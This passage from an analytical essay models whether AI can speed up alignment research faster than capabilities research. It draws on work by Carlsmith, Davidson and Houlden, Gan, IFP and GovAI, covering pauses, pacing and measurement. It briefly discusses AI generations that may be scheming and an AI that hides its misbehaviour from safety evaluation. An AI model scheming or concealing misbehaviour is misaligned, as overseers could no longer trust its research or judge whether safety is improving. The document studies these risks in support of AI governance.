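Real speedups are more likely to grow steadily. If the alignment speedup starts at 1 and doubles every year, it reaches 8 after three years, and the researchers finish (8 − 1) / ln 2, or about 10.1, years of work. That is just enough, but more than half of it gets done in the last year. If the danger comes three months early, they finish only 8.3 years of work.

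The ratio can also change over time. Suppose the alignment speedup doubles every year while the capabilities speedup doubles every two years, both starting from 1. The danger then arrives after about 2.1 years, and the researchers have done 4.6 years of work by then. The ratio to compare with 3.3 is now the average over capabilities progress, which is about 1.5. A high ratio in the final months helps only if a lot of capabilities progress remains.

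### Work that has to happen in order

Suppose four of the ten years form a chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. A million copies of an AI working at human speed would finish the other six years' work almost at once, but the chain would still take four years, one more than people have. To finish it in three years, AI has to make the chain 1.33 times as fast (serial uplift). If capabilities advance twice as fast, the chain has to go 2.7 times as fast.

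Waiting for training runs raises the speedup required. Suppose one of the four years of work is training runs that AI can't shorten. If the danger is a year and a half away, that leaves six months for three years of thinking, which requires a sixfold serial speedup. If capabilities advance three times as fast, the training runs take up the whole remaining year, and no speedup of the thinking is enough. The ratio is therefore a sufficient guide only for work that AI can speed up without limit.

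*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes a plan in which copies of one generation of AI work with people to do the research needed to align the next. Each round ends with an estimate of the probability that the next AI is not scheming. The hope is that if capability increases only slightly between generations, each generation can do the extra research needed to align the next.

Each generation then has its own deadline. Suppose the three years cover five generations of equal length, each needing two years' alignment work before developers build the next, and AI becomes more helpful as it improves:

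| Generation | Alignment speedup | Work done so far (years) | Work needed so far (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.0 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.4 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 8.4 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 12.0 | 10 |

The twelve-year total passes the test, but the work is behind schedule for the first three generations. If one of those AIs is scheming, the later research depends on an untrustworthy AI.

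Researchers can't always catch up by starting early, because some safety work can't be done until the system being studied exists. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that much safety research consists of testing existing models for dangerous abilities or hidden aims. Faster development gives researchers less time at each level of capability, and fierce competition also draws people and AI away from safety work.

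### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

Whether the ratio rises or falls depends largely on the capabilities loop and the safety loop, which Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes in more detail than his essay on automating alignment research does. It compares the capability frontier, the most capable AI a developer has built so far, with the safety range, the most capable AI the developer could handle safely. Both change over time, and the developer loses control if the frontier moves beyond the safety range.

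The capabilities loop advances the frontier, while the safety loop extends the safety range, so people can safely use more capable AI. The safety loop can win by outpacing the capabilities loop, which raises s in the sum, or by restraining it, which lowers c.

Carlsmith includes much more than alignment research in the safety loop. AI could also forecast risks, strengthen computer security against rogue AIs, or help rival developers negotiate and verify an agreement to slow down. An AI that was no good at alignment research could still be useful enough. For example, if it helped secure an agreement that delayed the danger by a year while alignment research was going four times as fast as normal, the delay would allow four years' worth of research at the normal pace.

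The safety loop depends on the capabilities loop for better AIs. Carlsmith notes that if people stop advancing the frontier, safety research can't draw on more capable AI either. During a pause, s may therefore stop growing. He also worries that the abilities needed for safety work will arrive much later than those needed for capabilities research, and Wehner's ranking of research areas is consistent with this.

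Carlsmith thinks developers should spend as long as possible in a "sweet spot", where AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot yet disempower humanity, given people's precautions. Better precautions would widen the sweet spot, but it may still be very short. If it covers half a year of progress at the ordinary rate and capabilities advance four times as fast, it lasts about six weeks. There may be no sweet spot at all if AI becomes dangerous before it becomes that helpful.

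A commenter objected that capability is not a single quantity, and that people's survival depends on the lines of every developer, not just one. Carlsmith replied that he had acknowledged both points and preferred a simple picture. The second point matters a great deal to the calculation, because a careful company might have a ratio of 5 internally, but the time it has left may depend on a rival that does hardly any alignment research.

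### How far progress could be compressed

The largest published estimates of c concern the period after AI has fully automated AI research. Davidson and Houlden, writing for Forethought, simulate what happens then if the amount of computing power stays fixed and nobody pauses to check or understand the results. They estimate how many years of progress, at recent rates, better software alone could squeeze into a short time:

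| Progress at recent rates | Chance it takes a year or less | Chance it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

For comparison, ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2. Davidson and Houlden think 30 years of progress in one year is out of reach without a radically new approach to AI.

In their model, automation first causes a jump in speed. After that, the time software takes to double is multiplied at each doubling by

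2^(p × (1/r − 1))

where p is the exponent for extra parallel labour and r measures the returns to software research. With p at 0.3 and r at their median of 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. If r is below 1, progress slows down again after the jump. Most of the acceleration in the median case therefore comes from the jump itself. Their median eightfold jump for software makes overall progress four times as fast, because computing power, the other half of progress, is fixed.

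Suppose AI becomes dangerous after three years of ordinary progress beyond full automation, and ten years of alignment work remain. If progress is four times as fast, those three years take nine months, and alignment research has to go 13 times as fast to finish in time. If they take four months, alignment research has to go 30 times as fast, and the four-year chain has to go 12 times as fast. The year of waiting for training runs would not fit in those four months.

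Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers. Computing power would probably keep growing, which would make progress faster than they estimate, but pausing to check the results would make it slower.

### Pausing and pacing

A pause adds time without requiring faster alignment research. With alignment research at four times its old pace and capabilities at twice theirs, the researchers were four years' work short. A one-year pause in capabilities research, with alignment research continuing at the same speed, closes the gap exactly. Without AI, the pause would have to last seven years. If the pause lasts p years, the alignment speedup needed is 10 / (1.5 + p):

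| Length of pause | Alignment speedup needed |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7 |
| 6 months | 5 |
| 1 year | 4 |
| 2 years | 2.9 |

A pause also produces more research when AI is more helpful, since a year's pause yields four years' work if AI speeds up research fourfold, but only one year's work if AI provides no speedup. This is why Carlsmith would use a limited amount of restraint in the sweet spot. He also sees reasons not to wait, because early restraint might give governments and companies practice, and people have good reason to doubt a promise to slow down at the last second.

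Several groups have proposed ways to slow capabilities. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools for an international effort to "pace" automated AI development. The same month, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported an AI Futures Project proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the example, a delay that long would let people finish the ten years' work without any speedup.

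Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, sets out four options that the AI Futures Project has listed:

- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, with all computing power serving customers;
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research;
- a rule that AI research must use models that are, for example, nine months old;
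- a cap on the risk each company may run, such as a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe, with outside assessors judging the risk.

The pause alone gains time but takes computing power from safety research, which then runs at half its usual speed in Gan's model. Minimum shares both slow capabilities and support safety research. Gan applies the rule about older models only to capabilities research, so safety teams could keep using the newest ones, which would raise the ratio directly.

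Gan, an economist, also models a more drastic policy. In his baseline scenario, a company spends half its computing power on capabilities and 5% on safety, and takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. The chance that people lose control along the way is 75%. Under the alternative, the company first pauses capabilities work for a year and puts all its computing power into safety. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then follow the original 18-month schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Customers get no computing power for the full 30 months. The risk falls to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes.

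Most of these figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan says they are not estimates. His main scenario is also pessimistic about the ratio: by the end of the 18 months, capabilities research is 28 times as fast as at the start, while safety research with its usual share of computing power is no faster. If AI did speed up safety research, a shorter pause might be enough.

The simple sum assumes that danger arrives on one date. Gan divides it into the danger of using a model, which grows every month, and the danger of building a stronger one, which depends on the size of the step. A pause stops the steps but adds months with the current model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which uses the same kind of model, notes that delay reduces risk only if the protection gained from research outweighs the danger of those extra months. In Gan's scenario,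 a year's pause at the start adds less than two percentage points of risk because the first model isn't very dangerous. A late pause might be more productive, but it can't undo the risk people took before it began.

Competition limits how long a pause can last. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country halted, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. A one-year pause would be just enough in the example.

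An August 2026 report from IFP, an American policy think tank, defines pacing more cautiously. Governments and companies would decide in advance which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Once AI crossed a threshold, companies would have incentives to move chips and staff into safety research, protection against AI's harms, or wider use of existing models. The report proposes no thresholds and wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to draft them with industry. This definition would allow a company to move all of those chips and staff into products, which would slow capabilities without increasing alignment research.

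### Measuring the ratio

Someone has to measure both speedups before a threshold can depend on their ratio. Chan and colleagues, in their March 2026 proposals for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, recommend that companies track how far AI automates safety and capabilities research separately. Five of their 14 metrics bear on the pace of progress. They rate how feasible each one is but don't put a price on it:

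| Metric | What it would show | Feasibility and costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tests (#1) | Gains on safety tasks against gains on capabilities tasks | High; designing tests, computing power, engineers' time | Tests leave out long, messy projects |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams (#2) | The same comparison, with human teams as a baseline | Moderate; expert participants and fixed rules for working with AI | Results are hard to compare over time |
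| Computing power needed for a given score (#5) | The pace of capabilities | Moderate to high; may require training extra models | Does not show what caused the gain |
| Staff surveys (#6) | Reported speedups in safety teams and in others | High; keeping up response rates | Answers are subjective |
| Headcount and performance by team (#11) | Whether AI changes some teams more than others | Moderate to high; companies already hold staff records | Hiring changes for many other reasons |

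Test scores and surveys are the easiest place to start, but most current tests cover software engineering. Someone would first have to write more tests for safety tasks such as interpretability and red teaming.

Surveys may estimate the ratio of safety speedup to capabilities speedup more accurately than either speedup alone. If safety staff and capabilities staff both overstate their speedup by a factor of two, the errors cancel. For example, true speedups of 2 for safety and 3 for capabilities would be reported as 4 and 6, and the ratio is 0.67 either way. The errors would not cancel if safety researchers overstated their speedup more, which is plausible because faults in their results are harder to notice.

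Randomised trials would avoid this problem but cost much more. The trial for alignment teams sketched earlier would cost about $2.3 million to detect a speedup of 1.5, and measuring a ratio would require a second trial for capabilities researchers.

Even good data on both groups would measure labour, not progress. If AI makes both groups' labour four times as fast but only capabilities researchers get four times as many chips, Greenblatt's formula gives a speedup in safety progress about half as large as the speedup in capabilities progress. The calculation should therefore include the share of computing power that goes to safety.

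Capabilities progress is easier to measure than alignment progress, but even there the evidence conflicts. IFP noted in August that Anthropic's own benchmarks showed faster progress, while Epoch AI's independent ones showed no recent speedup. METR later estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. In the example, whether a fourfold alignment speedup is enough depends on whether capabilities progress has doubled or not sped up at all. Alignment has no equivalent of the computing power needed to reach a given score, so nobody can check a claimed alignment speedup in the same way. Chan and colleagues expect that safety may be harder to accelerate because an AI that hides its misbehaviour makes it difficult to tell whether safety is improving.

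Companies would collect most of this information themselves and could understate automation to avoid regulation, so Chan and colleagues suggest having independent groups check it. Chan and colleagues also warn that many of the metrics show automation only after it has happened. IFP wants companies to publish similar data voluntarily but opposes requiring it by law.

### Two unknown quantities

The most obvious objection is that nobody knows W or D. The required ratio varies enormously within a plausible range:

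| Alignment work needed | Danger in 2 years | Danger in 3 years | Danger in 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 years | 5 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 30 years | 15 | 10 | 5 |

A developer that wanted to declare its AI useful enough could choose the top right corner. It also might not be clear when the work was finished.

This objection doesn't apply to one part of the definition. Whether the ratio is above 1 doesn't depend on W or D, so a company could find out whether AI was helping alignment more than capabilities without knowing how hard alignment is.

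For the rest, Gan suggests asking how bad the unknown quantity could be before a plan fails. In his scenario, safety research has to cut the final model's monthly risk by a factor of about 57, or 5.8 halvings. With every chip working on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months, and the developer has 30, including a year's delay. The plan can work only if safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes. A regulator that can't rule out a lower figure can't promise both the risk limit and the deadline. Gan stresses that nobody has measured this productivity, but the regulator can at least use the calculation to see which number to look for and how precise it has to be.

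### Work that serves both sides

Safety and capabilities research also overlap, which makes s and c hard to separate. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers. It makes models both better at doing what users want and more useful as products. The forum post *Dual-useness is a ratio* argues that it is both alignment and capabilities work, and that people should ask how much it advances each instead of putting it in one category. *AI acceleration from a safety perspective* gives another case, in which alignment researchers accidentally discover a more efficient way to train models.

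The sum implies that such a project is worth doing only if the alignment work it adds, divided by the time by which it brings the danger forward, is greater than the current alignment speedup. Suppose a project does the equivalent of half a year's alignment work at today's pace but brings the danger forward by 0.15 years. If alignment research is going at today's pace, the lost time would have produced 0.15 years of work, so the project is worth doing. If AI has made alignment research four times as fast, the lost time would have produced 0.6 years of work, so the project does more harm than good.

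This rule gets stricter as AI becomes more useful for alignment, because each lost month means more lost research. The rule also applies to building better research assistants for alignment teams. Carlsmith lists faster capabilities progress among the possible side effects of using AI for safety, and an assistant that runs alignment experiments well can probably run capabilities experiments too. If a developer releases it to everyone, c may rise as much as s.
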